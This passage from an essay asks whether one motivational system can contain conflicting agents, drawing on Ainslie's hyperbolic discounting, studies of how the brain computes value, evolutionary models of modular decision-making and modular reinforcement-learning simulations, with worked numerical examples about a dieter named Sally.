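Even circular preferences can come from a single chooser. Hayden and Niv note that someone following a simple rule may consistently prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. One such rule is to compare two flats on price, size and location, and choose the one that is better on at least two. Suppose flat A is the most expensive, the largest and the second best located. B is the cheapest, the second largest and the worst located. C is in the middle on price, the smallest and the best located. A beats B on size and location, B beats C on price and size, and C beats A on price and location. A committee of three people who each cared about a different one of these features would produce the same cycle if it voted on each pair. We can't tell from the choices alone whether they came from a committee or from one person following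 a rule. If they came from one person, the cycle arose from comparing three features, none of which is an agent.

### Systems that learn

Genes do not set most of an adult's preferences one at a time. Redgrave and colleagues expect the relative urgency of different behaviours to depend partly on inherited circuits and partly on experience. The simplest way to extend Spurrett's argument is to treat experience as another influence that sets preferences, alongside genes. If a shock makes one feeding site less attractive and a good meal makes another more attractive, learning has changed the weights, but Spurrett's conclusion stays the same.

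Hayden and Niv raise the more basic possibility that the system does not store values for its options at all. They describe the actor-critic model, a learning method in which a "critic" estimates how much reward to expect in a given situation. If an action turns out better than this estimate, the "actor" becomes more likely to repeat it, and if it turns out worse, less likely. Suppose four actions yield 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. The actor may end up always choosing the third, with strengths of 0, 0, 1 and 0 for the four actions. These strengths don't show that the fourth action was just as good as the third, or that the second was better than the first. The actor and critic share one reward, so they are not opposed agents.

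This kind of learning can also explain some odd choices. Hayden and Niv report an experiment by Stefano Palminteri and colleagues in which people learned about two pairs of options. Both options in one pair sometimes gave a reward, and both in the other sometimes gave a punishment. When the experimenters later set the worse of the rewarding options against the better of the punishing ones, people tended to pick the punishing one. We can explain this without supposing that part of them wanted to suffer. If they had learned which option to favour within each pair, rather than what each option was worth, they would pick the punishing option because it had been a favourite and the rewarding one had not.

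If Hayden and Niv are right, the claim that a single system contains only preferences needs rewording, since some systems may contain only tendencies to act. That would not support the view that such systems contain agents. A learner that can acquire whole new procedures is a harder case for the argument. Spurrett's list of possible changes does not include building a second planner with its own store of information. This omission is reasonable if the changes come from genes that can only turn something up or down, and Haig expects such genes to influence broad tendencies rather than micro-manage decisions. But open-ended learning might build a second planner, and the argument does not rule that out.

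### Dissociative identity

In dissociative identity disorder, a person seems to alternate between identities, often called alters, and one alter may not remember what happened while another was present. People with this condition might seem the most likely humans to contain several agents.

Steven Byrnes argues in *Rooting Out Free Will Intuitions* (revised in 2026) that switches between alters are closely related to ordinary changes in mood. He thinks it is tempting but wrong to see them as a civil war for control of the mind. In his view, people make this mistake because they imagine an active self that is the ultimate source of everything they want, so they expect someone with a very unusual picture of the self to have equally unusual motivation.

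Byrnes replaces the active self with a simpler account. Thoughts come to mind, and each has a valence, meaning that it is motivating or off-putting to some degree. Thoughts with positive valence persist and lead to plans, while those with negative valence fade. He uses the example of someone who wants to get out of bed but can't leave a soft pillow. The thought of being up and the feel of the pillow both have positive valence, but only the first is a thought about herself. She therefore experiences getting up as what she wants and the pillow as an outside force holding her back. Sally's craving for pie might feel foreign to her for the same reason, even if it went through the same process as her wish to keep to the diet.

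Byrnes allows that a person's self-model can affect motivation through associations between ideas. Someone who meets a dog as one alter may not remember the dog when he is another alter, because the memory is linked to the first. Someone might also make a promise as one alter and forget to keep it as another.

This exception matters more than Byrnes suggests. Two alters with separate memories could have different projects for years, and one might leave notes, hide money or make appointments to get its way while the other was in control. That would come close to satisfying Spurrett's conditions, even though both alters would use the same machinery to choose. Byrnes would probably reply that a person in a bad mood also does things that he regrets in a good one, and that forgetting a promise is not the same as opposing it. His case rests more on a general theory of motivation than on clinical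 studies of people with the disorder. It shows that different identities do not require different motivational systems, but it leaves open whether divided memory could support lasting opponents within one system.

### Whether the brain selects behaviour in one place

Spurrett's argument applies to humans only if their options compete under one procedure. Most of the evidence concerns two stronger claims that are easy to confuse with this condition: that a single brain region selects among the options, and that it measures every option on a common scale.

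Redgrave and colleagues propose that vertebrates have a central selector in the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, partly because this arrangement would need fewer connections. If every competing behaviour had to inhibit every other directly, *n* behaviours would need *n*(*n* − 1) connections. With a central selector, each behaviour would need one connection to the selector and one back, or 2*n* altogether. Ten behaviours would then need 20 connections instead of 90, and an eleventh would add two instead of 20. The selector saves connections only when there are more than three behaviours, since three need six either way.

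This explains why evolution might favour a central selector, but it doesn't prove that the basal ganglia are one. Redgrave and colleagues also accept that the brain makes selections at several levels. People can walk and chew gum at the same time because actions that use different muscles are selected separately, while a higher level selects the general aim that limits the choices below it. Direct inhibition between behaviours wouldn't make them conflicting agents either, because a network in which each option suppresses the others can still be a single procedure for finding the option with the most support.

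Other researchers have looked for the common scale in the brain. Levy and Glimcher (2012), in *The root of all value*, combined the results of earlier studies and concluded that the main area representing value on such a scale is part of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, which lies low in the middle of the frontal lobes. In one study, whose summary Bownds (2009) reproduces in *where our brain computes value*, researchers scanned people while they made real decisions about buying food, other goods and monetary gambles. Activity in a single part of this region rose and fell with how much people valued items of all three kinds. *Values encoded in orbitofrontal cortex are causally related to economic choices* (2020) argues that value signals in the neighbouring orbitofrontal cortex help cause choices.

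Hayden and Niv think researchers have read too much into this evidence. A more valuable option also attracts more attention and more vigorous action, so a neuron that seems to track value may be tracking attention or vigor instead. In an early study of monkeys, neurons responded weakly to an option when the alternative was better and strongly to the same option when the alternative was worse. On a true common scale, an option would have the same value whatever the alternative. The response looks more like the result of a comparison than an input to one, although defenders of a common scale can reply that neurons adjust to the range of options on offer.

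In *Is the core function of orbitofrontal cortex to signal values or make predictions?*, Zhou, Gardner and Schoenbaum (2021) suggest a stricter test of whether neurons represent value on a common scale. If neurons do, two offers of 0.1 millilitres of juice shown together for the first time should produce the same response as a single offer of 0.2 millilitres. As far as they knew in 2021, nobody had tried this. They add that animals that have experienced the values directly can make simple choices without the orbitofrontal cortex.

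A swarm of bees shows how selection could work without any central estimate of value. Nest sites differ in about 20 ways that matter to the bees, but Hayden and Niv report that a scout typically checks only three or four of these, and not very accurately. She then returns and signals how good the site seemed. Sites gain supporters at different rates until one wins, and no bee needs to know a site's full value. The scouts are whole animals, so they are much more like agents than any weight in a formula is. But they act as a team, because they have different information and all do better if the swarm finds a good home.

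Selection in the brain may be spread out in a similar way. Fine and Hayden (2021), in *The whole prefrontal cortex is premotor cortex*, propose that the entire prefrontal cortex is a hierarchy that strengthens and weakens possible plans, from general goals down to detailed actions. Chericoni, Fine and colleagues, in *Neural basis of compositional control* (2026), studied how people change goals while moving. Fifty healthy volunteers and 19 patients with electrodes in their brains to monitor epilepsy each used a joystick to chase fleeing prey around a screen for up to 20 seconds. When there were two prey, the more valuable one was also faster.

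The researchers estimated from each person's movements how strongly they were pursuing each prey, on a scale from 0 for the less valuable one to 1 for the more valuable one. People spent between 36 and 43 per cent of their time in the middle of the scale (0.15 to 0.85), apparently steering by a mixture of two plans. In a comparison covering 13 participants, a model that mixed the plans received an average probability of 84 per cent against two rivals, one of which allowed only all-or-none pursuit. Chericoni and colleagues warn that this shows only which of the three models did best. The models overlap, since the mixed model can imitate all-or-none pursuit by putting all its weight on one plan.

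The team recorded 254 neurons in the patients' anterior cingulate cortex, 546 in the hippocampus and 103 in the orbitofrontal cortex. Some neurons in the anterior cingulate became more active just before a person changed targets, even after the researchers allowed for speed, distance and other influences. The researchers could use activity in this region to tell which way the person was switching, with about 61 per cent accuracy before the switch and 62.5 per cent after it, where guessing would give about 50. Activity in the hippocampus revealed the direction only after the switch, with 64 per cent accuracy, and activity in the orbitofrontal cortex revealed it at neither point. The team concludes that the anterior cingulate adjusts the mixture of plans, while the hippocampus tracks the current state and the orbitofrontal cortex supplies information about value.

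These results count against the idea that the brain selects behaviour in one place, but they fit quite well with the idea that it uses one procedure. A single changing mixture described the pursuit of both prey, although several brain regions seem to contribute to it. The two plans often required different joystick movements, and both earned points for the same player. But the game measured every success in points, so it could not show whether one procedure also handles goals as different as Sally's, when she weighs a slice of pie tonight against a months-long diet.

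## Interests competing for one reward

The psychiatrist George Ainslie accepts most of what Spurrett assumes about a single system. In his theory, all of a person's options compete in one internal marketplace, and only for reward. But he thinks this marketplace produces lasting opponents. If he is right, a mind can contain conflicting agents without a second motivational system.

### How delay reverses a preference

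In a review of Ainslie's *Picoeconomics*, Bach (2002) describes a simple view of motivation in which desires work like painkillers and the stronger one always wins. Ainslie can accept this for any single moment, but he holds that the strengths shift as the rewards get closer, so the weaker desire can become the stronger one.

His reason is the way people and other animals discount delayed rewards, valuing them less the longer the wait. His formula is V = A/(1 + kD), where V is the present value, A is the size of the reward, D is the delay and k measures the chooser's impatience. The curve is a hyperbola, steep when the reward is close and nearly flat when it is far away.

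Suppose eating the pie is worth 50 to Sally when she eats it, and refusing it is worth 100 three days later, when she steps on the scales. Let k be 1 per day, which is very impatient but keeps the arithmetic easy. Ten days before the dinner, the pie is worth 50/11, or 4.5, and the diet is worth 100/14, or 7.1, so she intends to refuse. Two days before, both are worth 16.7. One day before, the pie is worth 25 and the diet 20, so she intends to eat it, although she has learned nothing new about either. When the cart arrives, the pie is worth 50 and the diet 25.

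Exponential discounting, which economists traditionally regard as rational, cannot produce this reversal. If each day of delay took a fifth off the value of any reward, the diet would be worth 5.5 and the pie 5.4 ten days before dinner, and 41 and 40 one day before. The diet would always be about 2 per cent ahead, because the three extra days of waiting would reduce its value by the same proportion each time.

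Ainslie (2021), in *Willpower with and without effort*, cites experiments across species to support hyperbolic discounting, but the evidence from adult humans is mixed. In studies of individual differences, exponential curves better fitted the financial choices of about half the participants. Ainslie replies that these people presumably discounted hyperbolically as children and later learned to compensate. That may be true, but the theory then fits both kinds of adult, so their choices alone cannot confirm it. He argues more convincingly against tracing all temptation to aroused appetite, since people can be impulsive even about money they will not receive for months, when hunger or craving can hardly be the cause.

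### What Ainslie means by an interest

In *Selfish goals must compete for the common currency of reward*, Ainslie (2014) calls the opponents "interests" and defines an interest as the set of behaviours and thoughts based on a particular source of reward. The word is awkward because biologists who speak of a gene's interests mean what would benefit the gene, which is not Ainslie's meaning. Sally's interest in pie might include a habit of noticing dessert carts, a vivid memory of the taste and a knack for finding reasons why tonight is special. Each persists because pie has rewarded it, much as a variant persists in nature because it has left descendants. No inner manager coordinates them. In *A Selectionist View of the Ego*, Ainslie compares the ego to Adam Smith's unseen hand, an order that emerges from a market without anyone directing it.

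The theory also explains why opposed interests can both last. If Sally discounted exponentially at the rate above, she would choose the diet at every dinner, and the behaviours that lead to pie would go unrewarded and fade. If she discounts hyperbolically, she prefers the diet most of the time and the pie for the last two days before dinner, so the habits that serve each interest can both keep being rewarded.

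Ainslie and Monterosso call the relationship between interests "limited warfare". This fits Sally quite well, since her two interests conflict over dessert but she would lose both rewards if she fell seriously ill. A review of Ainslie's *Breakdown of Will* similarly describes interests as "partially cooperating" populations that compete for selection, and so for survival.

### Acting against a later preference

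To meet Spurrett's second condition, interests must be able to do more than take turns being stronger. Ainslie describes several ways a person can act on one interest against another.

One is precommitment, which removes an option in advance. Sally can book a restaurant that serves no dessert, so that her later preference for pie will make no difference. She must book it more than two days before the dinner, while she still prefers the diet, because once the curves cross she will no longer want to.

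Ainslie reports an experiment by Molly Crockett and colleagues that directly compared commitment with resisting temptation. Men chose between seeing a less attractive erotic picture immediately and a more attractive one after a delay of up to ten seconds. In one condition they could commit themselves to waiting, and in another both options stayed open. The researchers looked only at the trials on which the men waited. When the men had committed themselves, they showed less activity than when both options stayed open in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, a region towards the top and side of the frontal lobes that is active when people resist temptation.

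A person can also control attention once the temptation is strong. Ainslie calls this suppression, a term he uses for any way of shutting out alternatives to a current intention without considering what they might be worth. In one of his early experiments, pigeons earned grain by not pecking a key for a few seconds, and they were seen pecking the wall beside it or turning around. Sally might talk to her neighbour and avoid looking at the cart. Temptation can also shut out alternatives, since a person absorbed in the smell of the pie may not think about the scales.

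Suppression complicates the idea that the most valuable option wins. In two studies Ainslie cites, stimulating the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex made people choose larger, later rewards more often, and disrupting it made them choose smaller, sooner ones. In both studies, how much participants valued the rewards did not change. A motivational system may therefore be able to keep an intention without giving it more weight. But suppression takes effort and does not last, because as soon as Sally asks whether the effort is worth it, she is comparing the pie and the diet again.

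### Today's choice as a precedent

Ainslie thinks that long-term self-control depends on resolve, which works by changing what a person believes is at stake. Suppose Sally eats out every ten days and the next dinner is tomorrow. If she considers only that dinner, the pie is worth 25 to her and the diet is worth 20. But if she expects to repeat her choice at the three dinners after it, she is choosing between four slices of pie and four good results on the scales. The pies are worth 25 + 4.17 + 2.27 + 1.56 = 33.0, and the diet is worth slightly more, at 20 + 6.67 + 4 + 2.86 = 33.5. If she counted only three dinners in total, the pie would still be worth more, at 31.4 against 30.7.

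Bundling helps because the pie has a large advantage only when it is close, while the diet is ahead in every later pair. Bundling would not make an exponential discounter more patient, because the option such a person prefers in one pair is the one they prefer in every pair.

A more tempting plan is for Sally to eat the pie tomorrow and keep to the diet at the next three dinners, which would be worth 25 + 13.5 = 38.5. But she could make the same plan before every dinner. If she makes an exception tomorrow, she has reason to expect another in ten days, and a series of exceptions is worth only 33.0.

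Ainslie compares this to a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by cheating in any one round but all do worse if everyone keeps cheating. The players are Sally's successive motivational states. Each state would do best if Sally ate the pie now and refused it later, but each has a reason to favor refusing now as long as the later states are likely to follow its example. Ainslie calls this intertemporal bargaining. A smoker who allows himself a cigarette on his birthday can keep his rule fairly safely because birthdays are rare, but he will soon have no rule if he also makes an exception whenever he has had a hard day.

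John Monterosso devised a thought experiment to show that the precedent matters. A smoker who is trying to quit craves a cigarette. If an angel tells her that she will smoke a pack a day from tomorrow, whatever she does now, refusing this cigarette seems pointless. Refusing also seems pointless if the angel tells her that she will never smoke again after today, because one cigarette does almost no harm. She has a reason to refuse only if her future smoking is still in doubt. The thought experiment is a good argument that people can treat a choice as evidence about their later choices, but it relies on our intuitions about the smoker, and a single far-sighted chooser could reason the same way.

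The experimental evidence is weaker. Ainslie cites two studies (Kirby and Guastello, 2001; Hofmeyr and colleagues, 2010) in which people became more patient when they chose between whole series of rewards. He concedes that the results were not dramatic, perhaps because the series were short and the rewards small.

In another experiment, Yves Le Yaouanq and Peter Schwardmann had 200 adults do a long, boring task twice, a week apart. Two days before each session, the participants stated how much they intended to do and guessed how much they would actually do. Before the first session, the researchers also asked how much they expected to revise these figures before the second. People who treated their own conduct as a precedent should have expected to learn from the first session, but the participants showed little awareness that they would. Ainslie objects that nobody had told them to control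 themselves, so they probably did not regard their intentions as resolutions. In 2021 he knew of no other experiment that had tried to reveal such self-prediction.

Studies of addiction offer more indirect support. People who lapse after abstaining often suddenly lose confidence that they can resist the next temptation. In a 1977 experiment that Ainslie cites, participants craved alcohol when they believed they had drunk some, whether or not their drink contained any. Other researchers found that Orthodox Jews who never smoke on the Sabbath had no urge to smoke then, though they had strong urges at other times. Ainslie takes this as evidence that resolve can be effortless when a person is sure of keeping to it. Massin and Gauchot (2021) accept his distinction between resolve and suppression but argue that all resolve takes effort, and that the apparent exceptions are habits formed by earlier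 resolve.

Sally's case suggests why she might need both resolve and suppression. If she adds up the same four dinners again when the cart is beside her, the pies are worth 58.5 and the diet only 39.3. To prefer the diet then, she would have to believe that about 200 later dinners were at stake, more than five years' worth. Resolve can therefore give her the right intention the day before, but she may need suppression to stop herself from redoing the sum at the table. The exact number of dinners depends on the example's steep discount rate, but Ainslie also thinks that suppression helps people carry out their resolutions.

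### Rivals, successive states or one curve

Sally's preferences ten days before the dinner and one day before it are incompatible, since she cannot both eat the pie and refuse it. They also pass the test of shared evidence, because she knows the same facts about the pie, the scales and the dates on both days. Sharing information between the two states therefore could not bring them into agreement.

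Sally applies the same formula on both days, but her aims can still conflict because her two states measure delay from different days. Similarly, two brothers who each want the larger slice of cake follow the same rule, but they conflict because each applies it to himself. The tactics that Ainslie describes give each of Sally's states a means of expression, so the two conditions seem to be met, provided that the conflicting parts can exist at different times.

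A bolder reading is that the interests compete at the same moment, as in one of Don Ross's models. In a variant that Foxall describes, a hyperbolic preference emerges from competition between brain regions that discount exponentially, some steeply and others less steeply.

Such a contest could easily produce Sally's reversal. Suppose one valuer keeps 30 per cent of a reward's value for each day of delay, the other keeps 95 per cent, and her behaviour follows the average of the two. Ten days before the dinner, the pie is worth 15.0 and the diet 25.7. At the table, the pie is worth 50 and the diet 44.2. We cannot tell from the reversal alone whether she has one hyperbolic valuer or two exponential ones. But if the two valuers were separate systems, they would not show that a unified system can contain conflicting agents. Ainslie does not rely on separate systems. He writes in *“Eyes open” self-control*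 that his account needs no separate faculty of will and no "incompatible goals among brain centers".

Ross's general view of agency makes the successive reading natural. For Ross, an economic agent is anything whose choices satisfy a small set of consistency axioms, and the mathematics does not specify how long an agent lasts. A human being can therefore become a new agent whenever her preferences change. Insects are good examples of simple economic agents, and people poor ones, because insects' preferences do not seem to reverse during their lives. The subtitle of Ross (2012), *The Economic Agent*, describes economic agents as "not human, but important". *The Quasi-Economic Agency of Human Selves* (Grayot 2017) explains that Ross regards a person as a complex aggregation of selves. These selves arise because people are under outside pressure to regulate their behaviour, which enables them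 to keep track of public norms.

If every change of preference creates a new agent, a man who merely lost his taste for coffee would become a new agent, though he would hardly be in conflict with his former self. Conflict requires one state to act against what another will want, as when Sally books the restaurant. Ainslie's theory accounts for this kind of action, which Ross's definition alone does not.

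Economists can also explain some inconsistent choices without dividing the chooser into several agents. Nagatsu (2011), in *The limits of unification for theory appraisal*, defends this approach against Ross. He discusses a different kind of reversal, in which people choose the safer of two bets but put a higher price on the riskier one. On the compatibility hypothesis, people give more weight to the size of the prize when they must answer with a sum of money. The same person weighs the bets differently depending on the question, so no second agent is needed. The popularity of multiple selves in economics is also weak evidence for them, since Mitrouchev and Buonomo (2023), in *Identity, ethics and behavioural welfare economics*, call them a "conventional assumption" in models of a person's well-being.

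Spurrett treats hyperbolic discounting as one more kink in a single system. One formula gives all of Sally's values, and we can use it to predict when she will change her mind without mentioning interests, which supports his view. But the formula does not predict that she will avoid certain restaurants or become good at finding excuses, so Ainslie's theory, which covers these tactics, is more than a description of one curve. The tactics depend on foresight and learning, which Spurrett's argument about genes leaves out.

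The successive reading fits the theory best, but it makes the opponents less like parts of a mind. When the pie is more attractive, Sally herself wants it, with all her memories and her full ability to plan. She also booked the restaurant, so the opponents are stages in the life of one person. The lasting collection of habits and thoughts that lead her to the pie is a better candidate for a part of her mind, but it seems to depend on her general ability to plan, as a smoker's craving may when he works out how to get cigarettes. *What Can't We Do with Economics?* (1997) calls Ainslie's interests "quasi-homuncular", or almost like little people. The qualification matters because the interests show that one system can produce lasting and even strategic opposition, but do not clearly show that the opponents are sub-personal agents.

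### Goals that serve themselves

In *The Selfish Goal* (2014), the psychologists Julie Huang and John Bargh go further than Ainslie in separating the competing interests from the person. They propose that goals drive behaviour, sometimes in contradictory directions and often without the person's awareness. An active goal can change what someone notices and does in ways that promote only its own completion, even at the person's expense. They compare this to how genes can spread at the expense of the organism carrying them. On this view, Sally's goal of eating pie would affect her as if it were selfish.

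Spurrett's reply, *Cui bono?* (2013), appeared in print alongside Huang and Bargh's article in 2014. He objects that they never explain what goals gain. Genes gain copies of themselves, but Huang and Bargh hardly mention replication, so goals must apparently gain something else. If goals gained whatever satisfies the person, they would be her preferences and would not be selfish.

Huang and Bargh could answer that they meant only that goals behave "as if" selfish. But genes behave as if selfish because the ones that get copied become more common, and completing a goal doesn't automatically make it more common. Sally's goal of eating dessert usually disappears once she has eaten it, so something else must explain why it comes back.

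Spurrett also asks how a selfish goal could motivate anyone. People weigh benefits such as food, money and status against drawbacks such as effort, pain and delay, and a goal must compete with their other options on the same terms. A goal that offered Sally nothing she responded to would have no effect on her hand. He adds that ordinary goals can conflict without being selfish, as when someone wants both to rest and to work.

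Ainslie makes a similar complaint but is more sympathetic, because he also thinks of the apparent self as a population of competing processes. Huang and Bargh rely mainly on priming, in which something in the surroundings activates a goal without the person noticing. Ainslie replies that they do not explain why one cue prevails over another, or why contradictory goals persist when one could win. He likens priming to hypnotic suggestion and points out that hypnotists cannot make people do things they find repugnant. He also notes that in all of Huang and Bargh's examples, the conflict is between a short-term reward and a long-term one, which is where hyperbolic discounting predicts that preferences will reverse.

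Ainslie's own theory explains how interests move people, since it holds that interests consist of behaviours that reward has selected. But it leaves him open to Spurrett's other objection, that if Sally's interest in pie is rewarded only by what rewards Sally, it may be just one of her preferences. Ainslie can answer that Sally has this preference at some times and the opposite one at others, and that she can act in advance to thwart a preference she will have later.

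## Systems built for one purpose whose parts pursue different goals

Ainslie's interests all depend on the same reward, which is why they look so much like Sally's own preferences. But a system with a single purpose could give each of its parts a separate reward. Courts in many countries work roughly like this. The purpose of a trial is a correct verdict, but the prosecutor tries to get a conviction and the defence lawyer tries to prevent one. This arrangement can help produce a correct verdict even if neither lawyer aims at one, because each has a reason to look for evidence that the other would rather ignore.

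In *An optimal brain can be composed of conflicting agents*, Livnat and Pippenger (2006) analysed decision-making structures mathematically and found that, under natural physiological limitations, an optimal system designed for a single purpose can include "selfish" agents in conflict with one another. Conflict can therefore arise within a collective even when natural selection acts only on the collective. This may help explain why natural selection has not removed inner conflict, which seems worse than a seamless way of making decisions.

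This claim is about what some optimal systems can contain, so it does not imply that human brains contain such agents. But it removes one reason for thinking that they could not. Spurrett's argument about single systems concerned builders with opposed interests, and these systems have no such builders.

A simple example, not taken from Livnat and Pippenger, shows why physiological limits matter. Suppose the food an animal gets from each action depends on ten yes-or-no facts, and its safety depends on ten others. A brain that stored the best action for every combination of facts would have to cover 2²⁰ situations, or about a million. Alternatively, one part could store how much food each action brings in each of 2¹⁰ food situations, and another could do the same for safety. Together they would cover only 2,048 situations and need much less storage. If an action's value is its food plus its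 safety, a brain that adds the two stored figures always makes the same choice as one with the full table, even though one part evaluates only food and the other only safety.

These parts are only lists of numbers, so they are far from being selfish agents. The example shows only that a good design can have parts that each respond to some of what matters for the whole system.

Limits on the brain can also produce odd behaviour without any inner agents. Livnat and Pippenger (2008) showed in *Systematic mistakes are likely in bounded optimal decision-making systems* that, for almost all behavioural tasks and a wide range of limits on a network's complexity, even the best possible decision-maker will make systematic mistakes. An animal that keeps making the same mistake may therefore have the best possible brain of its size, so we don't need to suppose that part of the brain is working against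 the rest.

### Conflict that protects against damage

In *Evolutionary Selection of Modular Decision Architectures*, the economists Bisin and Iantchev (2010) suggest that natural selection might also favour a divided mind because it copes better with damage. They compare two designs, each with three modules. In the unitary design, all the modules are connected to one another and together produce one response. In the modular design, two advisory modules have no direct connection to each other, and each recommends an action. A third module, which they call motivational, has its own reference action and carries out whichever recommendation is closer to it.

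Suppose the possible actions lie on a line and the best one is at 0. One adviser recommends 0, a faulty one recommends 2, and the motivational module's reference action is 0.5. The module carries out the first recommendation because it is closer to the reference action (0.5 away rather than 1.5), so the faulty adviser does no harm. The animal acts badly only if the reference action also drifts past 1. If both advisers recommended 0, the reference action would not matter.

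In Bisin and Iantchev's model, harmful mutations build up over generations. Each one changes the behaviour of the unitary design, but many have no effect on the modular design. In a stable environment, a population with the modular design therefore grows faster in the long run, even if both designs use the same amount of energy.

The comparison is closer when the environment fluctuates. Bisin and Iantchev assume that the unitary design can then adjust to changes that the modular design misses, but uses more energy. They prove that the modular design still wins if its precision, meaning its ability to tell different environments apart, is above a critical level, and that the unitary design wins if that precision is low enough.

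Bisin and Iantchev also calculate how common inner conflict would be in a small example. When the environment never changes, about 63 per cent of the population have modules with conflicting reference actions, yet almost everyone takes the best action. They are like the Sally who calmly declines dessert every evening because the same side always wins. When the environment switches back and forth every generation, 78 per cent have inner conflict, and between 45 and 90 per cent choose an action that is not the best for current conditions. Some have the right reference action for each environment but take a compromise action in both. Bisin and Iantchev think this variety benefits the population because, whenever the environment changes, some members already suit the new conditions and others need only a few mutations to do so.

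The model's modules disagree because of accumulated errors, not because their aims are opposed. No module has a reward, and an adviser gains nothing when the motivational module follows its recommendation.

Bisin and Iantchev regard their results as evolutionary support for economic models of multiple selves, including Thaler and Shefrin's planner and doer. The results may explain why a brain would have separate advisers, but they don't explain why a planner and a doer would have different time horizons. The proofs also depend on the assumption that every mutation affects a fully connected design. A connected network with enough spare capacity might survive damage just as well.

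### One learner or four

*Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues, 2022) describes a simulation in which the modules have separate rewards. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and learns which ones lead to reward. The researchers tested whether an artificial animal would meet its needs better with one learner for all of them or with one learner for each.

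The animal lived on a grid with four resources, which we can think of as food, water and so on, each most plentiful in a different place. It had an internal level for each resource, which started at 0.5 and had a target of 5. Standing near a resource raised the matching level, while all four levels fell by 0.004 at every step. An animal that stayed beside the food would therefore slowly run out of everything else. The animal could see only the nine squares around it, could move in four directions, and had 30,000 steps to learn to keep all its levels near their targets.

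In the first design, a single neural network received a reward for reducing the animal's overall distance from its four targets. In the second, each of four smaller networks received a reward only when its own level moved closer to that level's target. Both designs had the same total number of adjustable parameters, about 1.09 million. Each small network received the same information as the large one, including the levels that had no effect on its reward.

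At each step, each network gave every possible move a Q-value, an estimate of the future reward that would follow from it. The modular animal added up the four Q-values for each move and took the move with the highest total. If the food network gave north 5 and east 1, and the water network gave north 0 and east 3, north would win 5 to 4. The animal also made some moves at random, so that it would discover things it wasn't looking for.

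One experiment varied how long this random exploration lasted. The single learner did better with longer periods of exploration, up to the maximum of 10,000 steps. The modular animal matched or outperformed the best single learners even when it made random moves only 1 per cent of the time from the start. Dulberg and colleagues suggest that each learner's influence on the body's movements provided exploration for the others. When the food network prevailed, the body went towards the food, and the water network learned about places that its own choices would not have led to.

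In another experiment, the researchers tested how the animals coped with a sudden change by fixing one of the levels at 20 halfway through training, far above any value in the networks' earlier training. The modular animal kept its other three levels steady, but the single learner lost control of them and did not clearly recover.

The two designs also used different reward formulas, so this is weaker evidence for separate learners than it looks. The single learner was rewarded for reducing its total distance from its targets, calculated as the square root of the sum of the four deviations, each raised to the fourth power. A level fixed at 20 is 15 away from its target, and 15⁴ is 50,625, whose square root is 225. If another level was 1 unit short and then reached its target, the total fell from about 225.002 to 225, for a reward of about 0.002. Before the first level was fixed, with the remaining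 levels on target, the same improvement would have earned a reward of 1. It still earned 1 in the modular design, because each network's reward depended only on its own level.

The single learner may therefore have failed largely because the stuck level left it almost no reward for regulating the others. A fairer test would include a single learner rewarded for reducing the plain sum of squared deviations, which would avoid this problem. The reward formula is less likely to explain the exploration result, where no level was stuck, although it could have contributed.

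*Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), a larger study by the same group, compared the two designs in a variety of environments. Modular agents again explored without being made to and coped better with change. They were also better at keeping their levels steady as the number of conflicting needs grew. The researchers attribute the last two advantages to the built-in exploration and to a more efficient representation of the world. They suggest that the same principles may explain why people have so long described themselves as having multiple selves.

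Later work has mostly discussed these findings instead of testing them. *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)* (2024) describes the modular agent as a form of decentralised control, but its own simulated animal has only one learner and two resources. The review *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes such modular designs as more efficient in complex environments.

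Splitting a network into modules can also help when there is no conflict. In *Inductive biases of neural network modularity in spatial navigation*, modular agents handled unfamiliar navigation tasks better than undivided ones, even when the undivided ones had trained for ten times as long as usual. The modular agents did better because they learned how much to trust their observations relative to their predictions. Modules can help in this way even when an agent has only one destination, so a benefit from modules does not by itself show that conflicting goals are useful.

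### Rules for combining the parts

The rule that combines the modules' scores can matter as much as the scores. Suppose an animal's food module and safety module each score three options. Foraging in the open gets 10 for food and 0 for safety, hiding gets 0 and 9, and staying at the edge of the wood gets 6 and 6.

If the animal adds the scores, it chooses the edge, which totals 12, against 10 for foraging and 9 for hiding. If it follows the highest single score, it forages, because one module gives foraging a 10. Adding the scores favours options that are fairly good for both modules, whereas under the second rule the animal takes whichever option one module rates highest, however bad it is for the other.

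Adding the scores has a different weakness, because it assumes that one point of food is worth as much as one point of safety. If the safety module used a scale three times as large, hiding would get 27, the edge 24 and foraging 10. The animal would then hide, even though the safety module's scores for the three options would keep the same order and proportions.

Using only rankings to avoid the problem can leave the animal with no basis for choosing. The food module ranks foraging first, the edge second and hiding last, and the safety module ranks them in the opposite order. If each module gives two points to its first choice and one to its second, every option gets two points in total.

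If the scores are multiplied, tripling the safety scores doesn't change the order of the options, but adding the same amount to each safety score can. At first the edge has the highest product, 36, while foraging and hiding get 0. If the safety module added 10 to all its scores, foraging would get 10 × 10 = 100, the edge 6 × 16 = 96 and hiding 0. The animal would then forage, although the gaps between the safety scores had not changed.

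A theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow shows that such difficulties are systematic. Arrow considered rules that combine several individuals' rankings of at least three options into one consistent ranking. It seems reasonable to require that a rule work for any set of rankings, that it put one option above another whenever everyone does, and that its ranking of two options depend only on how the individuals rank those two. Arrow proved that the only rules that meet all three requirements copy a single individual's ranking. Using numerical scores instead of rankings doesn't help if the rule must ignore both the unit and the zero point of each individual's scale.

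Sooraj Bhat, Charles Isbell and Michael Mateas applied this reasoning to learning systems in *On the Difficulty of Modular Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Partial Programming* (2006). They distinguish systems whose modules share a goal from those whose modules may have conflicting goals. They argue that many methods suited to the first kind cannot be applied directly to the second, because those methods assume that the modules' scores are comparable. They propose treating the problem as scheduling instead, so that the designer has to state the trade-offs between modules.

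When a system is built for one purpose, that purpose can provide a common scale for comparing its parts' goals. If an animal's food and safety scores both measure how many surviving offspring it can expect to gain, the right way to combine them is to add them. Arrow's theorem therefore doesn't prevent natural selection from producing a good compromise between modules. But selection has to get the scale right as well as the modules, and an error in the scale could look just like one module dominating the other.

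Sometimes the scale should change. *Reward Bases* (Millidge, Song and colleagues) proposes that a circuit in the basal ganglia learns about different types of reward separately and then combines them according to the state of the body. In the example, great hunger might double the food scores. Foraging would then get 20, the edge 18 and hiding 9, so the animal would forage. The food module's greater influence would be appropriate, because a hungry animal should accept more danger to get food.

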